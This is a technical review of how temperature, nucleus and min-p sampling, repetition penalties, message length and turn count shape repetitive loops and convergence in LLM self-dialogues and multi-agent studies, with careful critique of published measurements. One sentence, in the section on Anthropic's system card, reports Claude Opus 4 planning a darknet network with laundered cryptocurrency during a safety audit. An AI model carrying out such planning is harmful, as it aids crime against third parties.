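Different samples of noise can also have similar embeddings, whatever the source of the noise. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text's embedding is the average of one vector per word, and that the vectors of any two different words have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Two blocks of 100 words, with no word in common, would then have a cosine distance of only 0.04. With 1,000 words each, the distance would be 0.004, because the differences between the words average out and leave the part that all words share. Real embedding models are more complicated, but the example shows how measured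 diversity can fall even as vocabulary increases 36-fold.

Kong and colleagues checked their measure against ratings from two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which judged how similar in meaning 200 pairs of blocks were without seeing the distances. The ratings tracked the distances well, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 (negative because a larger distance means less similarity). But all the blocks came from runs at the default temperature, so the check supports the measure for coherent text and does not cover text at T = 2.

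Another of their experiments produced the opposite error. They trained a small model, Qwen-7B, to give more diverse output, and its dialogues degenerated into repeated strings of nonsense. Because each run repeated a different string, measured diversity across runs went up. This was the only significant increase from any intervention they tried, and they do not count it as a success. Nonsense can therefore score as uniform if every run produces the same kind of random mixture, or as diverse if each run settles on its own string.

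Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that higher temperatures generally reduce diversity. Their result shows only that choosing tokens much more randomly did not make the conversations range more widely. The transcripts are not enough to determine whether the models would share a theme at T = 2. One way to test the embedding explanation would be to have the same models write at T = 2 from unrelated prompts, without any dialogue, and measure how far apart the texts are. If the distances were as small as in the conversations, the dialogue would not explain them.

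### Paraphrases and life stories that keep repeating

Simpler loops, in which a model repeatedly works on its own output, make it easier to see how temperature affects repetition while the text still makes sense. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text repeatedly for 15 rounds, seeing only the latest version each time. The texts soon began to alternate between two forms, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds before. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched between "In this way" and "In this manner", and between "safeguard" and "protection".

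Wang and colleagues measured the cycle with a periodicity score. They counted the character edits needed to turn each version into the one two rounds earlier, scaled this count from 0 to 1, averaged it over the rounds and subtracted it from 1, so an exact two-step cycle would score 1. At their default settings (temperature 0.6, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9), English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. In a later test with paragraphs, the scaled count was 0.68 between a single paraphrase and its source, and 0.20 between versions two rounds apart.

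They then raised the temperature for GPT-4o-mini. The wording varied more between successive versions, but the two-step cycle persisted. When they raised it further, the output became nonsense. The dialogues of Kong and colleagues showed the same pattern, with no intermediate range in which the model explored freely.

Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests why. After each round, a program changed 5% of the text. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, whereas swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. A moderately higher temperature probably acts more like synonym replacement, changing individual words that the next paraphrase changes back.

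The procedure also counteracts the randomness added by a higher temperature. In each round the model produced ten candidates and the software kept the most probable one, which favours high-probability wording at any temperature. When Wang and colleagues chose a candidate at random instead, the periodicity fell. The cycle's persistence under their default procedure is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary sampling, where the software draws one message and uses it.

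The results were different for a chain of translations. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated 30 news articles from English to French and back, at temperatures of nearly 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Near 0, the articles lost a little factual accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At higher temperatures they kept drifting from the original, fastest at 1.

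Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had found strong two-step cycles in translation too, with a periodicity of 0.87. The results are compatible because the measures compare versions that are different numbers of rounds apart. Each English version can closely resemble the previous one while small changes accumulate, making the hundredth very different from the first. So a high periodicity score over 15 rounds doesn't show that a text has stopped changing.

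In *AutoPersonas*, Li (2026) studied repetition in a longer and more open loop. A model invented a fictional person's life, five events a day for 40 days, with earlier events feeding into later ones. Li used keywords to sort the events into types of action, and counted an event as a repetition if its type had occurred before the current five-day window. Li ran one model, Doubao, at temperatures of 0.75 and 1.

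| | T = 0.75 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average repetition of action types | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Action types among 200 events | 11 | 11 |
| Share of the three commonest types | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| First window with at least 80% repetition | day 9 | day 8 |
| First window with at least 90% repetition | day 11 | day 9 |

Li concludes that the higher temperature redistributed events among existing types more than it created new types. For instance, events about caring for the person's father and family fell from 63 to 42, while those in the category "Waterline material processing" rose from 27 to 45.

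The 96% repetition figure is much less informative than it looks, because a program that chose each event's type at random from the same 11 types, with equal chances, would average about 95%. It would be expected to pass 80% on day 9 and 90% on day 10, almost exactly as Doubao did. With so few types, nearly all of them appear in the first week or so and almost every later event counts as a repetition, which leaves the measure hardly any room to change with temperature.

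A finer classification would have been a better test. Li found 27 themes in Doubao's 200 events when regrouping the original run by theme, but the temperature comparison used only the action types. It also used only one run at each temperature, and the model that summarised past events stayed at T = 0.2 throughout. The comparison shows only that raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1 did not visibly widen the range of activities in one simulated life.

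### Groups of models with a task or an opinion

Experiments in which models work toward a goal give some evidence about low temperatures, where self-dialogue studies have little. *GPTNT* (2026) is a benchmark in which models cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game. In preliminary tests at temperatures of 0.3 or less, the models got stuck in loops of repeated, unproductive thoughts and actions. The benchmark uses 0.6, partly for this reason and partly because of existing advice on preventing repetition in the weakest model tested. The loops were observed during setup and are not a measured effect of temperature, but they agree with the prediction that low temperatures keep models stuck in loops.

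Temperature can affect shared opinions differently from loops. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a model chooses between two opinions after learning how many others hold each. The researchers fitted a curve whose two parameters represent the pull of the majority and the model's own bias. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the curves were nearly identical at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

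Both parameters barely changed when T rose from 0.1 to 0.5. If temperature acted on an opinion as it acts on a single token, they should have dropped to a fifth of their value, because the softmax formula would divide the logarithm of the odds by five. This suggests that most of the variation came from something other than the final draw, perhaps from differences between the prompts.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agreement among models with the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. One quantity represents the pull between the models, and another represents each model's own bias. Raising the temperature weakened both, but at different rates in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, so there was no common temperature at which agreement broke down.

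This makes any temperature sweep harder to interpret. If a dialogue stops converging at a higher temperature, the models may be copying each other less, or each may have a weaker preference for the theme in the first place. A sweep alone cannot separate these explanations. A threshold found for one model also does not predict the threshold for another.

Temperature can also matter less than how a group is organized. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared two kinds of groups that generated research ideas at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. In one, three agents with equal standing took turns in a discussion, and in the other, an agent led the group. The group of equals produced more diverse ideas at all three temperatures.

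### Models that have few answers even at temperature 1

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early study of single replies, found one reason why ordinary temperatures have limited effects. It compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The base model had learned only to continue text. The chat model had received further training based on human ratings of its answers, a common way to make a model helpful and safe, or "aligned".

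Mohammadi had the base and chat versions of the model each complete the phrase "Grace Hopper was", about the American computer scientist, 200 times at T = 1. The chat model's completions fell into four clusters, while the base model's were scattered. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity between completions was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model.

The four descriptions also behaved like attractor states. Mohammadi took one of them and changed its second sentence to begin "She was not", which the chat model would not normally write. The model wrote a few unlikely words to fit the change and then returned to one of its usual descriptions.

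In another test, Mohammadi measured entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, over the five most likely tokens at each step. It averaged 0.96 bits for the chat model and 1.48 bits for the base model, against a maximum of 2.32 bits when all five are equally likely. At T = 1, the chat model was therefore sampling from sharper probabilities than the base model, much as if its temperature had been lowered. Mohammadi therefore calls the chat model "cold" and the base model "hot".

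Mohammadi argues that the chat model's attractors are more than an effect of low temperature, because the base model showed nothing similar even at low temperatures. The evidence about the base model at low temperatures is weak, since the three main experiments all used T = 1 and the remark about lower temperatures appears in the discussion without figures. The remark also cannot hold at T = 0, where a base model has essentially one completion for each prompt.

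It is also unclear how far the finding applies to dialogues. Kong and colleagues tried two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, and their dialogues converged as well, but neither was a base model. A more decisive test would lower a base model's temperature until its average entropy matched the chat model's, then let each model talk to itself. If only the chat model kept returning to a few themes, its training would have done more than sharpen the probabilities.

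## Nucleus sampling, penalties and other decoding rules

A temperature above zero changes the probabilities of a model's tokens but leaves every token possible. Most chat software can also exclude tokens from sampling, lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and cap the length of a message. Excluding tokens can keep a dialogue in a loop permanently, which temperature alone can do only at zero.

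### Top-k, top-p and min-p

The three common cutting rules all sort the tokens by probability, keep some from the top of the list and rescale the survivors so that they add up to 1. They differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, the k likeliest.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list until the probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.
- Min-p sets a cutoff relative to the likeliest token. If that token has a probability of 60% and min-p is 0.1, the software discards every token below 6%.

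The same top-p removes fewer tokens at a higher temperature. For example, the three tokens that could follow "Different gym, different" are "scale" (67%), "rules" (24%) and "octopus" (9%) at T = 1. With top-p at 0.9, "scale" alone does not reach the required 90%, but adding "rules" brings the total to 91%. Top-p therefore removes "octopus", and the other two rescale to 73% and 27%. At T = 2 the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. The first two now fall short of 90%, so top-p keeps all three.

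| Chance of drawing "octopus" | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 2% | 9% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| Min-p = 0.1 | 0 | 9% | 19% |

The table assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p. If the order is reversed, top-p removes "octopus" using the T = 1 probabilities, and a temperature of 2 then flattens the remaining two probabilities to 62% and 38%. The chance of "octopus" at T = 2 is either 19% or zero, depending on the order. Top-k gives the same result in either order, because temperature never changes the ranking.

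With a realistic vocabulary, the order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can decide whether the text makes sense. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, one token fits and all the others score 15 points lower. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, the fitting token has a probability of less than 2%, so top-p keeps about 90,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 90%, and 98% of draws are still unsuitable. If top-p is applied first, the fitting token has a probability of 97% and is the only one kept, so nucleus sampling protects the text from the high temperature only in this order. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the fitting token in either order.

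*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p for high temperatures. One of its examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off just before the word "light". At T = 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2% and still allows words such as "water" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) point out in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that min-p's developers applied temperature after truncation in their first study with human raters and before it in their second. A methods section that gives only "T = 2, top-p = 0.9" could describe either order.

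### Why researchers began to cut the tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and produced 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to the model.

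| Source of the text | Passages that end in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Top-k = 40 with T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| T = 0.9, no cut | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Top-p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| T = 1, no cut | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |

Always choosing likely text produced loops. Beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones, continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling at T = 1 without excluding unlikely tokens almost never produced loops, but the text became nonsensical and included invented words such as "umidauda".

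Holtzman and colleagues blamed the nonsense on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up often enough to derail a passage. Top-k removes the tail, but a small k discards good options where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in bad ones where only one fits. Nucleus sampling adjusts how many tokens it keeps at every step. If p is too low, it removes so many that it behaves like greedy decoding, and the loops return.

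Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why discarding low-probability tokens works. They proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token above it has nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language, which the model only approximates.

The tail of unlikely tokens is much less of a problem for today's strongest models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, users of that Anthropic model must keep temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.99 or higher. That is close to the uncut sampling that made GPT-2 incoherent, unless the provider applies a further cut that users can't see. Smaller models still benefit from cutting the tail. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Mistral 7B solved 17.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at T = 1 with no cut and 27.7% with top-p at 0.9.

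### How a cut can close a loop

Low temperature makes it rare for a dialogue to leave a theme, but cutting low-probability tokens can make it impossible. Suppose the stock line about climbing grades has a 92% chance of opening the next message, and six new subjects, each starting with a different token, share the other 8% equally. At T = 0.5 with no tokens cut, the chance of a new subject falls to 0.13%, or about one message in 800. At T = 1 with top-p at 0.9, the chance is zero, because the stock line alone exceeds 90%.

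The dialogue could still change subject later in the message, wherever the model is less certain of the next token. A theme that can be worded in many ways has many such points, but a verbatim loop may have none, because repetition makes every token more certain. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, and this held for most of the phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. If repetition has raised the probability of each token in a 12-token exchange to 95%, sampling at T = 1 without truncation reproduces the whole exchange 54% of the time. Adding top-p at 0.9 raises this to 100%, because only the 95% token is kept at each step.

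Cutting unlikely tokens also violates a premise of Zekri and colleagues' theorem, which is that every token keeps some probability. Dialogues with different openings can then end in different loops and never leave them.

If this reasoning is right, a model sampled at T = 1 will escape from loops more often with top-p at 1 than at 0.9. Kong and colleagues tested thirteen kinds of intervention on their dialogues, but not changes to top-p.

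### Similar answers under different samplers

The best evidence on truncation rules and themes comes from single answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. At T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Different models also gave similar answers. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

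Jiang and colleagues describe these settings as highly random, but top-p at 0.9 makes them more conservative than sampling from the model's own probabilities. Their second test used less conservative settings, with T = 2 and min-p at 0.1. The share above 0.8 fell to 61.2%, though 81% still exceeded 0.7. Because they changed the temperature and the truncation rule together, the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

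Researchers disagree about how much sameness these numbers represent. Jiang and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, most of which respond to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. By this standard, a score above 0.7 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

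Some sameness remains after this correction. Similarity exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often among the answers in the min-p test as among the pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues' chart appears to show averages for each request, whereas the comparison uses single pairs. The answers also tended to share the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, and it found that 90.2% used a river.

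Jiang and colleagues took the min-p result as a sign that users should not have to rely on decoding settings for variety, and that developers should also address the problem in training. The result would be more informative if min-p were known to increase variety. Nguyen and colleagues reported that human raters found min-p's output better and more diverse, but a 2025 reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out a third of the raters' scores, those for plain sampling with no cutoff. Only one of twelve comparisons between min-p and the other samplers, on quality against plain sampling at T = 3, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

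That one result agrees with the arithmetic above, in which min-p keeps text coherent at temperatures where other methods fail. It does not follow that high temperatures are worth using. Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics scores for Mistral 7B show the difference:

| Problems solved | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p = 0.9 | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

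Min-p is far ahead at T = 1.5, but both methods score about twice as high at T = 0.7. These mathematics scores measure accuracy but not variety. The second study found the same pattern in the human ratings, however, where min-p led only in conditions that gave it lower quality and diversity scores than other available conditions did.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect on single answers. In the 2026 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve topics, with temperature and top-p nominally unchanged. Two rewordings, one that cast the model as a poet and one that asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. These results suggest that an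 unusual opening may do more than an unusual sampler to start self-dialogues on different subjects, though single answers cannot show whether the dialogues would stay on those subjects.

### Penalties on repeated words

Penalties reduce the scores of tokens that have already appeared, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every earlier occurrence. A presence penalty subtracts an amount once, however often the token has appeared:

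new score = old score − count × frequency penalty − presence penalty (if count > 0).

A repetition penalty, which is common in software for open models, divides a positive score by a number slightly above 1 and multiplies a negative score by it.

Suppose that "scale" has appeared ten times, and "rules" and "octopus" never. At T = 1, a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowers the score of "scale" from 2 to 1 and its probability from 67% to 42%, level with "rules". A presence penalty of 0.5 would lower the probability to 55%, and a repetition penalty of 1.2 would lower it to 59%. The effect of the repetition penalty depends on the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the original probabilities, but dividing the new score of "scale" by 1.2 would lower it from 12 to 10, moving "scale" from first place to joint last.

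In a self-dialogue, a penalty's effect depends on which text the software counts. Each message is a separate request, with the earlier conversation included in the prompt. If the penalty counts only the message in progress, it resets every turn. It can then prevent repetition within a message, but two copies of GPT-5.2 could still keep exchanging the same two lines indefinitely.

If the penalty counts the whole conversation, it also affects ordinary words. In a dialogue of 24,000 tokens, "the" might occur 1,000 times. A frequency penalty of 0.1 would then subtract 100 points from its score and in effect ban it. A presence penalty stays the same however often a word occurs, but after a few messages it applies to nearly every common word equally and hardly changes their relative odds.

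Even a well-chosen penalty acts on tokens rather than meanings. If it discourages "grades" and "scale", the model can make the same point with "ratings" and "system". Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment gives some support for this, since replacing words with synonyms barely disturbed the two-step cycle. A penalty could therefore turn a verbatim loop into a dialogue that keeps its theme in new words, and a researcher who counted only repeated phrases would mistake this for an escape from the loop.

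### Penalising repeated meaning

Kong and colleagues tried a method that targets meaning more directly, which they call history-conditioned avoidance decoding. They adapted it from a technique for writing varied stories and applied it to Llama 3 8B, an open model. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It takes the likeliest candidates, between 5 and 15 of them, with more when the model is less certain.
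2. It collects up to six different messages that the speaker wrote or received in the previous three rounds.
3. It estimates how closely each candidate would make the new message resemble each of these. It uses both the model's internal representations and the embedding of the message so far.
4. It takes each candidate's highest resemblance to any of the messages, subtracts a penalty based on it from the candidate's probability, and picks the candidate with the best result.

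The last step scores each token as (1 − α) × probability − α × 2 × resemblance, where α varies with the model's uncertainty. With α at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.6 and a resemblance of 0.7 scores −0.4. A token with a probability of 0.2 and a resemblance of 0.4 scores −0.3, so it is chosen even though it is only a third as likely.

Over 200 rounds, with three runs per condition, the vocabulary grew but the range of meaning did not. Diversity within runs averaged 0.110, compared with 0.144 under standard decoding, but this difference was not statistically significant. Diversity across runs fell significantly, from 0.214 to 0.108, so the separate dialogues had become more alike in meaning.

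However, the experiment changed two things at once. Standard decoding samples tokens at T = 0.9, while the avoidance method always takes the candidate with the best score. The runs may have become more similar because they lost this randomness. A comparison with greedy decoding on the same model would separate the two effects. The method also penalizes only recent subjects. A subject that the copies dropped four rounds ago carries no penalty, so they could rotate through a few themes without ever triggering it.

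### Longer messages

Kong and colleagues also raised the cap on message length from 200 to 1,500 tokens. Within-run diversity did not change significantly for any of the four models. Cross-run diversity fell for all of them:

| Change with the longer cap | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.007 | −0.083 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.013 | −0.025 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.048 | −0.099 |
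| Phi-4 | +0.058 | −0.195 |

The cross-run change is statistically significant for every model except GPT-4-mini. Kong and colleagues tested each model separately, and DeepSeek-V3's result would not remain significant after correcting for the four tests. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 would, though they come from three runs per condition.

Allowing longer messages evidently did not help the dialogues diverge. Part of the fall may come from the measurement, since longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. But that should also have lowered within-run diversity, which rose slightly for two of the models. Longer messages may also let each copy end with its usual summary or list of next steps, which the shorter cap would have cut off.

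### Models with fixed or hidden settings

Other Claude models have limits like those of Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's forum post from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Claude Fable 5, released in June, accepts only the narrow range described above and has no top-k setting. Its successor, Fable 5.1, has the same programming interface, according to Anthropic's migration guide, so it probably has the same limits.

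OpenAI ties sampling settings to reasoning, as GPT-5.2 showed. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, summarises the rule as "Reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters." GPT-5.6 can run without reasoning, but according to OpenAI's guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. If the older rule still applies, GPT-6.1 Sol's temperature can't be adjusted. APIYI, which resells access to models, tells customers to remove the temperature setting from chat requests when they switch to GPT-6 Astra.

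Uniform settings are hard to achieve even in a study that aims for them. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to use the same temperature and top-p for four Google, six Anthropic and five OpenAI models, but had to make an exception for one provider.

Some services silently discard a setting instead of rejecting it, so the experimenter gets no warning. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. Kong and colleagues list this model among those they ran at a temperature of 0.9. Depending on how they accessed the model, 0.9 may be the temperature they requested and not the one the model used.

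Their temperature results for GPT-5.6 Luna raise a similar doubt. Raising the temperature from 0.9 to 2 cut cross-run diversity by 0.34 for Phi-4 and 0.25 for GPT-4-mini, whose text became incoherent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, diversity changed by only 0.02, well within the noise, and the printed examples of incoherent text at T = 2 come from the other three models. Luna may be robust to high temperatures, but the data would look much the same if the setting had never taken effect.

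Experimenters can check this before a long run by asking the model for a random animal 100 times at the lowest temperature the service accepts and 100 times at the highest. If the two sets of answers are equally varied, the setting is probably inactive, or the model is so certain that the setting hardly matters. Either way, a temperature sweep on that model would reveal little about its dialogues.

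A setting fixed by the provider does not prevent replication if the provider discloses it and keeps it the same. An undisclosed setting can change without notice, so a later team that sends identical requests may get different dialogues from what appears to be the same model. For hosted models, a usable record therefore includes the exact model version, the date, the service that relayed the request, and whether each setting was sent or left unset. With open models, researchers can also choose whether temperature is applied before or after truncation, and confirm from the token probabilities that both took effect.

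## How dialogues change as the number of turns grows

Experimenters can choose the number of turns even when a model's provider fixes the temperature and hides the other settings. Their choice can change how they describe the model, because a short run may miss behavior that appears later. For example, two copies of Claude Opus 4 typically discuss consciousness in their first messages and may exchange little but emoji by turn 30.

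### From philosophy to near-silence

The best-known account of such a progression comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the company's tests of the two models before release. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The conversations usually developed as follows:

1. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence.
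2. The copies then thanked and admired each other at length, and their language became poetic or spiritual.
3. By turn 30, most conversations had arrived at cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or near-silence, in which a message was blank or held only a stage direction such as "[Perfect stillness]".

Anthropic's account of the experiment gives no temperature, top-p or limit on message length. It also doesn't define a turn, so "30 turns" could mean 30 messages or 60. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess these settings, and the results don't show how much the progression depends on them.

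Word use was similar across 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total, and the other 199 averaged only 1.4. A single run that keeps repeating one symbol can therefore dominate an average over many runs, and its effect grows the longer it continues.

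In a variation of the experiment, the copies could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically had not reached the spiritual language, emoji or silence.

Spiritual language also appeared outside self-dialogues. In automated safety tests, an auditor gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions entered the same spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with Opus 4 planning a darknet network with laundered cryptocurrency and ended with it writing short lines about a "gateless gate" and the Buddhist title "Tathagata".

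The 13% figure depends on the 50-turn limit as much as on the model. If the chance of entering the state were the same at every turn, 13% by turn 50 would mean 8% by turn 30 and 24% by turn 100. The real chance probably varies from turn to turn, but any such figure should be reported with the number of turns. Most of the open-ended self-dialogues had become spiritual by turn 30, when the rate in the audits was almost certainly well below 13%. A task and a partner with its own aims evidently delay or prevent the change in most cases.

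### How later Claude models end their conversations

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. For each model, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns, opening with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the share of conversations with each topic or ending. A dash means Anthropic's text gives no figure.

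| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

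With 200 conversations, chance can shift a share near 50% by about seven percentage points either way, so the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could be noise. The disappearance of spiritual bliss is too large to be noise, since 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in it and none did from the 4.5 generation onward.

This disappearance seems to contradict the results of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, whose dialogues between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss before the halfway point, message 30, and stayed there. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, since bliss appeared so early, but the definitions might. Anthropic describes the state here as long sequences of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues' judge model checked for a drift into gratitude and meditative language. A calm exchange of thanks could therefore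 count as bliss only under Lopez-Sola and colleagues' definition. Their framing prompt, which told both speakers that they were AI agents, may also have contributed.

A similar problem affects comparisons between Anthropic's own reports. In 2025, Anthropic found that nearly all of Opus 4's conversations explored consciousness or related questions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the 2026 results, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations. Both figures can be right, because a conversation may explore consciousness early and then spend most of its turns on something else. The opening prompts were also worded differently.

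Anthropic also looked at how long substantive conversation lasted before it degraded into repetition or noise. That figure would be better evidence of the effect of length than any ending is, but the published account doesn't include it. Anthropic reports only that some conversations opened with a small task the copies had invented, and that this structure faded within a few turns. After that, the models either signalled that they wanted to stop or drifted into repetitive loops. As in 2025, Anthropic does not state the temperature.

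Anthropic does not report this experiment for every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and its card for Claude Opus 5, from July, have no section on self-interactions. Their chapters on model welfare cover interviews, task preferences and signs of emotion in training and ordinary use. Outside experimenters would therefore have to test whether these models also finish by discussing their inability to end the conversation.

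### Debates that start together and grow apart

In Anthropic's experiments, length mostly changed the topic and style of a conversation. Ko and Geiping studied when in a conversation models become distinguishable from each other. They opened each 20-turn debate with a neutral statement about the topic, so all the models first responded to the same text. They then converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding of all messages on that topic. This removes most of the topic's effect and leaves differences due to the model, its role and the stage of the debate.

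Ko and Geiping averaged each model's path over the 20 topics and found that the paths began in a shared region and gradually separated towards endpoints specific to each model. The first message answers a prompt the model didn't write, but later messages increasingly respond to text in the model's own style, so a small initial difference can grow over many turns.

Average paths make this separation look cleaner than it is. Averaging over 20 topics reduces random scatter by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so two average paths can end far apart even if many of the individual debates overlap. This is consistent with the weak separation that half of the models showed on the companion score.

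The repeated runs that ended in comparable regions used three random seeds, the numbers that initialise the software's random draws. A model's endpoint is therefore unlikely to be the result of a single chance draw, but three runs of some settings are too few to show how often a run ends somewhere else.

This study defines a debate's endpoint as its last message, whether or not the debate had settled by then. The Claude Opus 4.5 debates stopped after 10 turns to save money, so the study compares that model's tenth message with the twentieth message of the others. If debates move further apart as they get longer, some of the difference between Opus and the other models may be due to length.

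The partner also affects where a model is by turn 20. Ko and Geiping measured how far two different models move together with

contraction = 1 − (distance between their endpoints when they debate each other) / (distance between their endpoints when each debates a copy of itself).

If two models end 0.8 apart when each debates itself and 0.6 apart when they debate each other, the contraction is 25%. Often one model moved more than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and pulled its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Haiku's habit matches Anthropic's finding that half of the model's open-ended self-dialogues were mainly about the conversation. The two teams used different prompts and tasks, so the habit probably comes more from the model than from either setup.

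### A thousand rounds

Twenty or thirty turns are too few to show whether a dialogue has settled. Kong and colleagues ran dialogues of 1,000 rounds and examined whether the text's distance from the opening was still growing in the second half. Late in the runs, this distance averaged 0.192.

Kong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the last 500 rounds of all 15 runs together. The distance rose by 0.0011 per 100 rounds, with a p-value of 0.597, meaning that a slope at least this steep would turn up about 60% of the time if the true slope were zero. They estimate that an average change of 0.010 remained before the end of the runs, about a twentieth of the distance already covered.

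A non-significant slope does not prove that movement had stopped. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.004 per 100 rounds, so over 500 rounds the average distance could have fallen by about 0.015 or risen by about 0.03. Even the larger change is small next to 0.192, so the plateau is real for the average of the 15 runs. Individual runs could still have been rising or falling, because opposite trends cancel out when the runs are pooled.

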